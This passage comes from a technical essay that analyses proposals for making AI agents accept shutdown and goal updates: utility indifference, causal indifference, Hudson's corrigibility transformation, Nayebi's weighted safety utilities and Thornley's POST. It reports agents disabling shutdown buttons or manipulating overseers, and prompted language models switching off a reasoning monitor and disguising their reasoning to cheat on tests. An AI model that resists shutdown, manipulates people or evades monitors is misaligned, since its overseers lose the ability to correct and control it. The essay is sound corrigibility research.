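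In another simulation the compensation was exactly right, and the agent could press or disable the button during a production step. Holtman varied how many cars the factory made in that step. At 99 percent of normal output, the agent left the button alone. At 100 percent it was indifferent among leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. At 101 percent it always pressed or disabled the button.

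A gain this small can lead to a large loss. Carey describes an agent whose reward function has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error. In half of the faulty cases, the agent causes a loss of 50 unless someone shuts it down. It always obeys a shutdown command, but it can take a detour that prevents it from receiving one. Its reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect from the point where it reaches the button. If the detour slightly reduces its reward, the faulty agent doesn't take it, and a person who gives the right instructions can expect a value of 0.9. If the detour slightly increases its reward, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's hardware, the faulty agent always takes it. The loss of 50 then happens 5 percent of the time, for an average of −2.5, and no instructions can make up for that because the highest possible value in the game is 2.

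Carey also considers a payment that keeps the agent exactly indifferent between reaching the button and avoiding it. With this payment, the theory often doesn't determine what the agent will do. The designers could add a rule that an indifferent agent defers to the person, but this agent would be indifferent whenever it could shut down, so it would always defer and lose its autonomy.

A more practical remedy is to make interference harder. In one of Holtman's designs, the agent's core keeps its normal goal only as long as it receives signed messages from a remote operations centre, and people "press the button" by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, which takes far more resources than cutting a wire. Engineering choices partly determine c, the resources needed to interfere, and making c large may be easier than making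 x small.

### When the error cancels

The payments in the table above were chosen in advance. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presented an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to manipulate how people select its values. Holtman takes from that paper the idea that the agent should compute its own compensation when the button is pressed. The payment is the agent's estimate of what it could have earned under its normal goal, minus its estimate of what it will earn under the shutdown goal. Adding this payment to what the agent expects to earn under the shutdown goal gives exactly the value of carrying on.

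Suppose the warehouse robot wrongly believes that running forever is worth 12. It then expects 12 if nobody presses the button and a payment of 12 if somebody does. The error is the same in both cases and cancels, so the robot still gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Its beliefs and its reward can both be badly wrong without giving it a motive to touch the button. Holtman's proofs therefore also cover agents that are still learning how the world works, if their beliefs at any one time are consistent. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, calls balancing an agent's indifference near-impossible, which is fair if people have to work out the payment themselves but too pessimistic if the agent computes it.

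The cancellation requires the agent to use the same estimate for the payment and for the choice. Suppose one part of the robot's software computes the payment and another part plans, and their estimates of the value of running forever have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the robot loses a full day's reward by interfering, it presses its own button about 2.5 percent of the time. If it loses 0.1, it interferes in one direction or the other about 64 percent of the time. Holtman also multiplied the whole correction by 0.9, and the agent again had a weak incentive to lobby.

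Even perfect cancellation doesn't create a margin, because it removes x from the comparison but leaves c, which the agent also has to estimate. If disconnecting the button lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, but the robot misjudges its normal reward under each plan by up to 0.02, it may conclude that disconnecting is better. The condition from the previous section applies with D = c, so the robot is safe only if c is more than twice the largest error it can make in estimating each plan's reward.

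The agent must also have a reason to keep the compensation term. Holtman offered the factory agent free petrol cars to delete the term from its reward function. It refused four cars and accepted six, and then started lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Designers can set this margin as high as they like, but if the penalty is very high, the agent might spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to anyone who made even a barely credible threat to tamper with its reward function.

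### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent plans almost as if nobody will ever press the button. Holtman's factory agent knew exactly when someone would press the button, yet one step beforehand it stopped production to improve its petrol assembly line, which it then never used. It also wouldn't give up a single car to protect the electric-car equipment it would need after the press. When it could build a second assembly line with its own controller, it was indifferent between a controller that obeyed stop signals and one that didn't.

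Holtman dealt with the last two problems by adding a large penalty whenever the agent would be unable to achieve a minimum level of its shutdown goal if switched to it. The penalty misses some cases, such as a helper that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* also calls for an AI that wants to preserve the switch that changes its goal, even if it can modify itself. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but warned that this wasn't guaranteed. The AI might, for example, place a higher value on defecting in futures where X never comes up.

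Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what else has to be true for indifference to lead to safe shutdown. Their model has the same three steps as that of Soares and colleagues, and they look for three properties:

- *Obedience*: if the person asks for a shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any other agents it has built.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks whenever, given what they can see, a shutdown would be better for them than letting the agent continue.
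- *Caution*: a shutdown would not leave the person with negative expected utility. This rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable.

An agent with all three properties is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that its expected value to the person is never negative. (Their Theorem 14 shows that obedience and vigilance also keep the person in control through a wide range of changes of mind.)

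Proposition 16 covers utility indifference. It assumes that the designers penalize a failure to shut down heavily enough, and it has four conditions:

1. If the agent's first move is the best one for its normal goal, given that no request comes, the person stays vigilant.
2. After any such first move, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Under every policy, there is some chance that the person asks for a shutdown and some chance that they don't.
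4. Whatever the agent has done, a shutdown would not leave the person with negative expected utility.

The resulting agent is vigilance-preserving, cautious and obedient to the requests that people actually make. The proof doesn't cover obedience to requests that would never normally come. The second condition is demanding because an indifferent agent makes no effort to stay able to obey. The condition fails if the agent's best first move is to build a helper that can't be stopped.

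Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, partly fixes this. The agent scores each plan in two imagined worlds. In one, something outside its control sets the instruction to "carry on", and the plan earns its normal reward. In the other, the instruction is "shut down", and the plan earns the shutdown reward. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total. Nothing it does can change the instruction in either world, so it gains nothing by trying to influence the person. It also loses reward in the shutdown world if it has built a helper that won't stop.

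Proposition 17 therefore needs only two conditions. Some obedient plan must exist, and the optimal plans must be cautious and keep the person vigilant, at least when the penalty for not shutting down is large. If both hold, the agent is fully shutdown instructable and would obey even a request it had no reason to expect.

These results treat obedience and influence very differently. Obedience has a margin, because the penalty for ignoring a request can be as large as the designers like. Suppose the robot's normal reward is between 0 and 10 under any plan, and the penalty is k. An obedient plan scores at least 0 in causal indifference, while a plan that ignores a fraction q of requests scores at most 10 − kq. A robot with a planning error of e therefore satisfies

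$$q \le \frac{10 + e}{k}$$

With k = 10,000 and e = 1, it ignores at most 0.11 percent of requests. Vigilance has no such bound. Carey and Everitt assume that the optimal plans preserve it, but a nearly optimal agent might choose a plan the assumption doesn't cover.

The assumption can fail for optimal agents too. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person would prefer a shutdown half the time, and asks for one in exactly those cases unless the agent has manipulated them. The agent's normal reward is slightly higher if it manipulates, as it might be for a chatbot that earns reward for long conversations. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates the person, however small the extra reward, and then does exactly what they ask. The person's expected utility is −1/4, while an immediate shutdown would have given 0. Indifference removes only the motive to manipulate people in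 order to stay on.

### The corrigibility transformation

The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) also compensates the agent, but adds a bonus to break the tie. It covers all updates to the agent's goal that people send through an approved channel, including shutdown. The method changes the agent's situation and reward in three steps.

The agent first gets the option to refuse updates without losing any utility, so every action has a version that accepts updates and a version that refuses them. An agent that wants to keep its goal can then refuse updates, and has no reason to sacrifice utility to keep its goal another way, such as by disconnecting a button.

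The agent then gets a new reward for each action, equal to its own prediction of how well it would achieve its original goal if it took that action and refused updates. It receives this reward immediately, before carrying out the action, and the amount is the same whether it accepts or refuses updates. The agent is also myopic, with a discount factor of zero, so it considers only the current reward when choosing an action.

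Finally, the accepting version earns a small bonus δ. If Q is the predicted value of an action combined with refusal, the rewards are

$$R(\text{action, refuse}) = Q, \qquad R(\text{action, accept}) = Q + \delta$$

For the warehouse robot with a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Choice on the first day | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
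| Sort parcels, accept shutdown | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Disconnect the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot sorts parcels and accepts shutdown. The option to refuse is essential even though the robot never uses it. Without that option, disconnecting would be worth 9 under the original goal and sorting would be worth 8.2, so a reward copied from those values would lead the robot to disconnect.

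Myopia matters for the bonus because a robot that cared about future rewards would want to avoid shutdown so that it could collect more bonuses. The reward also arrives before the action takes effect, so the robot gains nothing by tampering with its goal or with the software that makes the predictions.

The robot makes two choices at once, with different margins. The margin for accepting an update rather than refusing it is the bonus of 0.1. The prediction Q is the same in both versions, so an error in it cancels, as it did when the robot computed its own compensation. A robot with a planning error of e, measured in the new reward, refuses updates with probability at most e/δ. The designers can lower this bound by raising δ.

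The robot prefers sorting to disconnecting by a margin of 1, the day's reward it would lose by disconnecting. A larger bonus doesn't widen this margin, because the robot can collect the bonus with either action. Its prediction errors don't cancel, because it has to predict the values of two different actions. It chooses correctly as long as each prediction is off by less than 0.5. If disconnecting took only a hundredth of a day, the margin would be 0.01, and each prediction would have to be accurate to within 0.005.

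If disconnecting the button took no time, the robot would again be indifferent between disconnecting it and leaving it alone. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so engineers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel leaves it at least slightly worse off. Carey's case, in which removing the button brings a small gain, is worse because the robot would disconnect the button and still collect its bonus for accepting shutdown commands, even though they could no longer reach it.

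Hudson's formal definition of a corrigible goal permits this. It requires only that the best actions stay the same if updates could never change the agent's goal, and a robot that dismantles its button for the spare parts would do so whether or not updates could change its goal. The transformation therefore replaces a tie with a margin for accepting updates, but it relies on the same cost c as utility indifference to protect the channel.

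Hudson proves that, until the first request for an update, the transformed agent performs as well by its original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. An extended version also discourages the agent from creating incorrigible successors, with a penalty larger than anything it could gain from them. The designers need to know which actions create such successors, and Hudson doesn't offer a general way to identify them.

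### Tests in small worlds and on language models

Hudson first tested the method on small neural networks that move around a grid. To reach a goal square worth 32 points, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 percent chance of sending a shutdown signal. One tile was an approved channel and the other was not. Each had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the unapproved tile and accept any signal from the approved one. Hudson trained 64 networks for each of five methods, with these results when both tiles were active:

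| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the approved channel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6% | 11% |
| Reward of 2 for accepted shutdowns | 6% | 11% |
| Reward of 128 for accepted shutdowns | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation (bonus of 8) | 89% | 3% |

The signal came only 90 percent of the time, so 89 percent is close to the maximum. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the channel instead. When the approved tile was already disabled, every network trained with the transformation reached the goal.

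In the other grid, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked. Picking a supervised unripe fruit had a 90 percent chance of triggering an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. After standard training, agents refused the update about 95 percent of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit. With the transformation and a bonus of 2, agents accepted an update in 95 to 98 percent of runs, depending on how much fruit there was.

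Agents given a reward of 64 for accepting updates did nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, with 96 percent of runs ending in an accepted update, but only 74 percent did where fruit was scarce. These agents also often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one that would trigger an update. This is a known problem with rewarding shutdown too much, and the transformation avoids it because its bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives.

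These results suggest that networks can learn the transformed goal from approximate predictions, at least in very simple worlds. But the bonuses were large, and the networks had been trained on good routes before the shutdown test. Reaching a button also took extra steps, each of which reduced the value of the goal by 5 percent because the discount factor was 0.95, so neither grid tested what happens when interfering carries no such penalty.

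The language-model experiment used 64 programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests a program can pass only by cheating. Hudson prompted three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, to cheat on these problems. Hudson also told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat, and that disguising their reasoning could help. The monitor was a fourth model, Qwen3.5-122B.

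In one condition, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they could turn off the monitor by writing a line to a settings file. They did so in 141 of 192 runs (73.4 percent). In another condition, they had the same option, but their goal was a description of the corrigibility transformation in words. They turned off the monitor in 2 of 192 runs (1.0 percent).

| | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5-Turbo |
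|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor, ordinary goal | 87.5% | 32.8% | 100% |
| Disabled the monitor, transformed goal | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised its reasoning, ordinary goal | 46.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Disguised its reasoning, transformed goal | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The models cheated about as often as before, in 92 percent of runs compared with 87 percent, and the monitor caught them nearly every time in both conditions.

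This is much weaker evidence for the transformation than the size of the drop suggests. The transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that simply follows instructions would leave the monitor on, whatever its incentives. The fall in disguised reasoning is harder to attribute to a direct order, since the new goal didn't mention disguise. But the new goal also left out the phrase about not getting caught, which had given the models a reason to hide their intentions. Hudson didn't test an ordinary goal with the added instruction "do not disable the monitor", which would have helped to separate these explanations. The models also received no numerical bonus and no training on the transformed reward, so the experiment can't show how large δ would have to be for a language model. Hudson expects that applying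 the transformation in training would make the behaviour more robust, and leaves that test to future work.

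## Guarantees from ranking safety above the task

Hudson's bonus gives an agent a reason to accept updates, but the agent leaves its shutdown button alone only if disconnecting it reduces the agent's utility. Nayebi instead scores safe behaviour directly. The assistant earns most of its points for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible steps. The task is worth so few points that no success at it can make up for a lapse in safety.

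The setting is again a single round in which the assistant acts at once, waits for approval or switches itself off. The assistant also sends the human a message. The game is called the partially observable off-switch game because the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation.

### Five utilities and their weights

Five separate utilities score the round. The weights in the last column are an example.

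| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing, down to −1 | α₂ = 6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of side measures stays as it would have been, down to −1 | α₄ = 2 |
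| Task | between −B and B, here with B = 1 | α₅ = 0.1 |

The side measures can be anything the designers want to keep unchanged, such as the power supply or the assistant's own values. The assistant maximizes the weighted sum of the five scores. The weights have to decrease down the list and meet three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

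Here c is the possible negative impact score closest to zero. The example sets c = −1, so every step has either no impact or the greatest possible impact.

The first condition comes from comparing the lowest score for waiting with the highest score for acting without approval. An assistant that waits, lies, has the greatest impact and fails at the task scores 10 − 4 − 2 − 0.1 = 3.9. One that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly scores −10 + 4 + 0.1 = −5.9. Waiting therefore always scores at least 9.8 more than acting without approval. Similar comparisons give the conditions for truthfulness and impact.

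Under the conditions of Nayebi's exact theorem, every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and has zero impact. Within those limits it does the task as well as it can, but it asks permission for everything. The result holds for any human, however irrational or badly informed, and for any task utility between −B and B.

The proof assumes that a truthful message with zero impact is always available, which may be false if the approved action itself changes one of the side measures. The claim about truthfulness is also slightly too strong. Suppose the warehouse robot is 99 percent sure that a conveyor belt is clear, and the operator will approve its plan only if it says the belt is clear. Task utility is 1 with approval and −1 without, so making the statement gains 0.2 after weighting. The 1 percent chance of being wrong carries an expected penalty of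 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. The optimal robot therefore makes the statement, which is false 1 percent of the time. The theorem holds for statements that the assistant's own observations settle, but an assistant that can't see everything will sometimes be honestly mistaken.

Nayebi calls this scheme lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Strictly, the scheme is a weighted sum, which gives a single number. This seems to conflict with another result in the paper, that no single stream of reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. In those environments, the agent can rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as large as anything it could earn without rewriting it. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights make safety dominate the task. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi objected to finite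 penalties for resisting shutdown because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any of them. The weighted sum also relies on finite penalties, but they suffice because the task utility has an upper limit.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) solves a version of the shutdown problem with a lexicographic utility, in which any difference in the upper layer outweighs every difference in the lower one. When the paper adds noise, it assumes that the noise affects only the lower layer. This matters because noise in the upper layer would override everything below it. If deference came strictly first and an error in the assistant's learned deference score made one way of waiting score 0.000001 higher than another, the assistant would choose it even if it involved a lie. If deference instead had a weight of 10, the same error would change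 the total score by only 0.00001, while a lie would lower it by 8. Finite weights are therefore more robust for an assistant that learns its priorities.

### The bound for an imperfect assistant

The three conditions leave three margins:

$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \qquad \Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \qquad \Delta_3 = |c|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$$

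In the example they are 9.8, 5.8 and 1.8. They are the least an assistant loses by not waiting, by lying and by having an impact. An assistant with a small planning error can't lose these amounts often. Nayebi bounds each kind of failure separately and adds the results:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}), \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}$$

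The learning error here is the largest difference between the learned weighted sum and the true one. With these margins, C is about 0.83. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 0.83 × 0.05, or about 4 percent.

If the human is vigilant and immediate shutdown is not harmful on average, the people involved can expect to lose at most 0.04 in task utility. They benefit overall if the assistant is worth at least 0.043 when it behaves safely. Without vigilance, they may not benefit. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible assistant produces a utility of −2.

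The constants could be smaller. Nayebi's proof converts from the true objective to the learned one and back, and each conversion adds twice the learning error. If planning error is measured as loss under the assistant's own objective, one conversion is enough and the 4 can be a 2. Comparing each unsafe choice with a completely safe one, instead of correcting one fault at a time, also makes the smallest margin sufficient. With both changes, the bound is 0.03/1.8, or 1.7 percent, which is the earlier bound e/D with an allowance for learning error.

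Multiplying every weight by ten helps only if the errors don't grow with the weights. It multiplies the margins by ten and cuts C to 0.083, but both errors are measured in the units of the weighted sum. Suppose the designers know each of the five utilities to within 0.001. The weighted sum can then be off by 22.1 × 0.001 = 0.0221, and without any planning error the published bound is 7.3 percent. After the multiplication, the sum can be off by 0.221, and the bound is still 7.3 percent. The planning error also grows tenfold if the planner stops searching once it is within a fixed percentage of the best score.

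Choosing the best ratios between the weights would lower the 7.3 percent only to about 5.4 percent. The ranking protects very well against mistakes about the task, because the margins already allow for any task utility between −B and B. It offers no such protection against mistakes about deference, truth or impact, which carry nearly all the weight.

The result is also sensitive to how small an impact can be. If the designers track ten side measures and a step ruins one, the impact score is only −0.1.

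| Mildest possible impact score | Δ₃ | C | Bound with both errors at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 0.83 | 4% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 8% |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 5.27 | 26% |
| −0.1 | 0 | infinite | none |

Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to the next multiple of some step, so that the mildest score can't be close to zero. With a step of 0.5, this restores a margin of 0.8. But if the robot's estimate of a harmless action's impact is off by 0.001, rounding turns that error into 0.5, which becomes 1 in the weighted sum and makes the bound on the failure probability about 6. Nayebi's other suggestion, ignoring impacts below a threshold, doesn't create a gap, because an impact just above the threshold still carries almost no penalty.

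### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the guarantee to an assistant that plays T rounds and maximizes its discounted total. A safe choice now might lead to worse scores in every later round, so each margin has to cover the whole future as well. If Bmax is the sum of the weights, with the task's multiplied by B, the condition is

$$\Delta_j > 2B_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{for } j = 1, 2, 3$$

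In the example, Bmax is 22.1 and the smallest margin is 1.8, so the discount factor must be below 0.039. No choice of weights can raise this limit above 1/11. If the smallest margin is m, the impact weight α₄ must be at least m, and so must α₃ and α₂, which rank above it. For Δ₁ to reach m as well, α₁ must be at least 2m. The weights therefore sum to at least 5m, and m can exceed 10mγ/(1 − γ) only if γ is below 1/11. With such a discount factor, the assistant values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, whereas the warehouse robot's discount factor was 0.9.

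In the appendix to the first version, from July 2025, Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3, a figure reached by raising α₄ without counting the rise in the three weights that have to stay above it. For more patient assistants, Nayebi recommends clipping (capping) the rewards, but this also shrinks the margins. If every round's reward lies between −M and M, no margin can exceed 2M, and the right-hand side of the condition is already 2M at γ = 1/2. The version published in workshop proceedings in February 2026 keeps the same condition.

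The guarantee can fail without this restriction. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9 and an inspector who visits today will shut it down if it asks for approval. From tomorrow, its supervisor approves everything. If the robot waits for approval, it scores 14 today. After the shutdown it can earn nothing more for deference, and at most 4 a round for making no false statements, so its discounted total is at most about 50. If it acts without approval, it scores no worse than −14 today, even if it loses every point for switch access and impact. It then earns 14 in every later round, for a discounted total of at least about 112. The points meant to reward deference therefore give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown.

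The designers could remove most of this incentive by crediting a switched-off assistant with the full 14 points in every remaining round, so that it would lose only task utility by being shut down. If safe choices are always available, the margins would then have to exceed only 2Bα₅γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.18 for a task weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9. The smallest margin would be 1.98, leaving 1.8 to spare. This credit resembles the payment in utility indifference, but it wouldn't have to be exact, because the spare 1.8 would allow for an error of nearly 0.2 per round.

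There is a separate problem with the constant in the many-round bound, which multiplies the errors by

$$1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$$

With the example weights, a discount factor of 0.03, and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.14 for one round. For two rounds it is 4.7, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. Getting it below 1 for ten rounds would require both errors to be around 0.000000000000001. The bound is approximation-robust in form, since halving the errors halves it, but with errors of 0.01 it is vacuous beyond one round.

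The bound grows this fast because Nayebi measures planning error from the start of the game, which allows guaranteed failure later on, as with the robot that disconnected its button on day 23. A discount factor near 1 would slow the growth, but the condition on the margins rules this out. If the designers can limit the planning error from every round onwards, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

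The theorem's two other conclusions are even weaker. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 and tracks how far people have lost control. If the assistant never raises the meter on average, the probability that it ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For a level of 0.5 and ten rounds, the bound is 98.8 percent. Ville's inequality, a standard result, gives a better bound. It implies that a meter that can't go below zero and never rises on average has at most a 10 percent chance of climbing from 0.05 to 0.5, over any number of rounds.

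The remaining conclusion is that people are better off with the assistant than with immediate shutdown. Nayebi proves this when the errors are below a limit proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task utility in any safe round. Since task utility can't exceed B, the limit is never above zero. It reaches zero only if every safe round is as good as possible, and then the errors have to be exactly zero, so this part of the guarantee is knife-edge as stated. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that shutdown might be worth B in every round. If shutdown is always worth zero, the same argument works for any positive g and small enough errors.

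The many-round theorem also covers assistants that create other agents, provided each new agent inherits the same five utilities. That may not be enough to keep a group corrigible, since Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, 2026) show that individually corrigible agents can become collectively incorrigible when they respond to one another strategically.

### What is left to learning

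In the first version of the paper, Nayebi argued that the design reduces the remaining safety problem to an ordinary machine learning problem. Training from human feedback usually merges every norm into one learned score, and nobody can tell in advance when the task will outweigh honesty or obedience. With five separate utilities, the proofs settle the priorities and the designers only have to measure each utility accurately. They can test each measure separately, find which one failed, and collect more data for it. The score from ordinary human feedback can serve as the task utility, where its mistakes matter least.

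Nayebi suggested a stand-in for each safety utility in current language models:

- For deference, the probability that the model produces the token that ends its output.
- For switch access, an estimate of how the model's behaviour affects whether people can still reach the off switch.
- For truthfulness, checks of its statements against retrieved documents.
- For low impact, distances between the model's internal representations.

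Deference is the easiest of these to get right. In the game, a few lines of code can record whether the assistant waited, with no learning required. The proposed stand-in, how readily a model ends its output, is less direct because the model may still take a consequential step before stopping. Impact is harder because a model can represent two situations similarly even when they differ greatly in the world.

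Truthfulness is the clearest example of how strict the theorem's accuracy requirement is. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. Suppose a learned lie detector outputs +1 or −1 and is wrong about one history in a million. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but its largest error is 2, or 8 after weighting. The bound on the failure probability is then about 27, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A detector with only these two outputs must be right about every history for the bound to be informative.

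A weaker theorem could use the average error over the histories that occur, but the assistant helps to choose those histories. Ordinary machine learning usually tests a model on examples that the model didn't select. If a false statement gains 0.2 in weighted task utility and the detector scores it as true, the assistant has a reason to make it, and the other utilities might not penalize it. Nayebi is right that the design makes the incentives visible and easier to test, but the assistant still has an incentive to exploit errors in the safety measures.

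Nayebi made more modest claims in the later version, dropping the word "implementable" from the abstract, along with the sentence about an ordinary machine-learning task. Nayebi now presents the framework as a guide to what researchers should estimate and says it is not a turn-key solution for current language models. In the January 2026 talk, Nayebi added that whether a given failure probability is acceptable depends on where people deploy the system.

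Nayebi also recommends repeated audits in case someone tampers with the utilities. No program can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever misbehave, because such a program could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi argues that an auditor can check safety efficiently over a limited number of steps. That result defines "safe" as having zero probability of misbehaviour, but the test in the July 2025 appendix runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in 20 percent of runs would normally pass. A stricter auditor could require zero failures, but even a thousand runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence and in the situations tested.

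## Guarantees from having no preference about when shutdown comes

Nayebi's guarantee is only as good as the designers' measures of deference, honesty and impact. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes a safeguard that needs none of those measures. The agent can have almost any goal, including a bad one, as long as it has no preference about when it shuts down. Utility indifference has the same aim but relies on the outcomes having equal utility. Thornley wants the lack of preference to persist even when the agent misjudges how much each outcome is worth.

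A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, from its first action to its shutdown. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley proposes that agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). If shutdown comes tonight either way, the warehouse robot would prefer sorting 200 parcels to sorting 100. But it would have no preference between sorting 100 parcels before a shutdown tonight and any number before a shutdown tomorrow.

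### Indifference and preferential gaps

Someone choosing between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills is indifferent between them, and adding a dollar to either envelope would make them prefer it. Decision theorists call such an improvement a sweetening. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, contrasts this indifference with the case of a person who can't decide between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown. A slightly higher salary for clowns probably wouldn't make that person prefer clowning. The person has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after some sweetenings.

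A single utility scale can't represent a preferential gap, in which an agent has no preference between two options even after one is slightly improved. If careers as an accountant and a clown had equal utility, a better-paid clown career would have to rank above the accounting career. An agent that satisfies POST therefore needs a separate scale for each trajectory length. A robot that satisfies POST has no preference between shutting down tonight in return for a payment and running forever, because the two trajectories differ in length.

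| Payment for shutting down | Estimated value of running forever | Robot with one scale | Robot with a scale for each length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | chooses at random | chooses at random |
| 10.01 | 10 | always shuts down | chooses at random |
| 10 | 12 | always keeps running | chooses at random |
| 0 | 1,000 | always keeps running | chooses at random |

The robot that scores trajectories on a separate scale for each length can get those scores wrong by any amount without forming a preference about when shutdown comes, because it never compares scores across lengths. When people have no preference between two options, a large enough improvement to one of them usually creates a preference. For example, most people would become clowns for ten million dollars, even if they had no preference between that and another career at ordinary pay. POST requires a preferential gap, meaning a lack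 of preference, that persists however much one option is improved. Thornley sees no reason to think that such gaps have a maximum size.

### From POST to neutrality

A robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to disconnect its shutdown button would not be safe. Thornley answers that deployed agents choose between lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) rather than trajectories of known length, and that a competent agent assigns some probability to every length whatever it does. For instance, operators might not press the button, and an attempt to disconnect it might fail.

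Suppose the robot thinks the button has a 20 percent chance of being pressed if the robot leaves it alone, and a one-in-a-million chance if the robot spends the first day disconnecting it.

| | Leave the button alone | Disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if shutdown comes after the first day | 1 | 0 |
| Value if shutdown never comes | 10 | 9 |
| Expected value | 8.2 | 9.0 |

Disconnecting the button has the higher expected value, but leaving it alone is worth 1 more at each trajectory length. A neutral agent always decides such cases by comparing the options at each length. More exactly, if two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths, and the agent likes the first at least as much given each length and more given some length, it always chooses the first. A neutral agent therefore never shifts probability between shutdown times by choosing a lottery that is worse at some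 length and better at none.

Thornley derives neutrality from POST in two steps. The first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same set of possible lengths. Designers could train this directly, or it follows from three further conditions:

- *Negative Dominance*: the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
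- *Acyclicity*: its preferences never run in a circle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if it has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, then it also has them in the clearest cases, where one option is better with high enough probability and never worse.

The last two conditions together rule out preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and an agent makes money over a short or a long trajectory.

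| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option gives a better trajectory than the next in two states and a trajectory of a different length in the third. If a two-thirds chance of a better trajectory were enough for a preference, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on to F, and then F to A. Longer cycles extend this argument to stricter thresholds.

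The second step needs a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. If an ice cream shop picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between any of the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between trajectory lengths won't give up anything to make some lengths more likely. This property is called neutrality.

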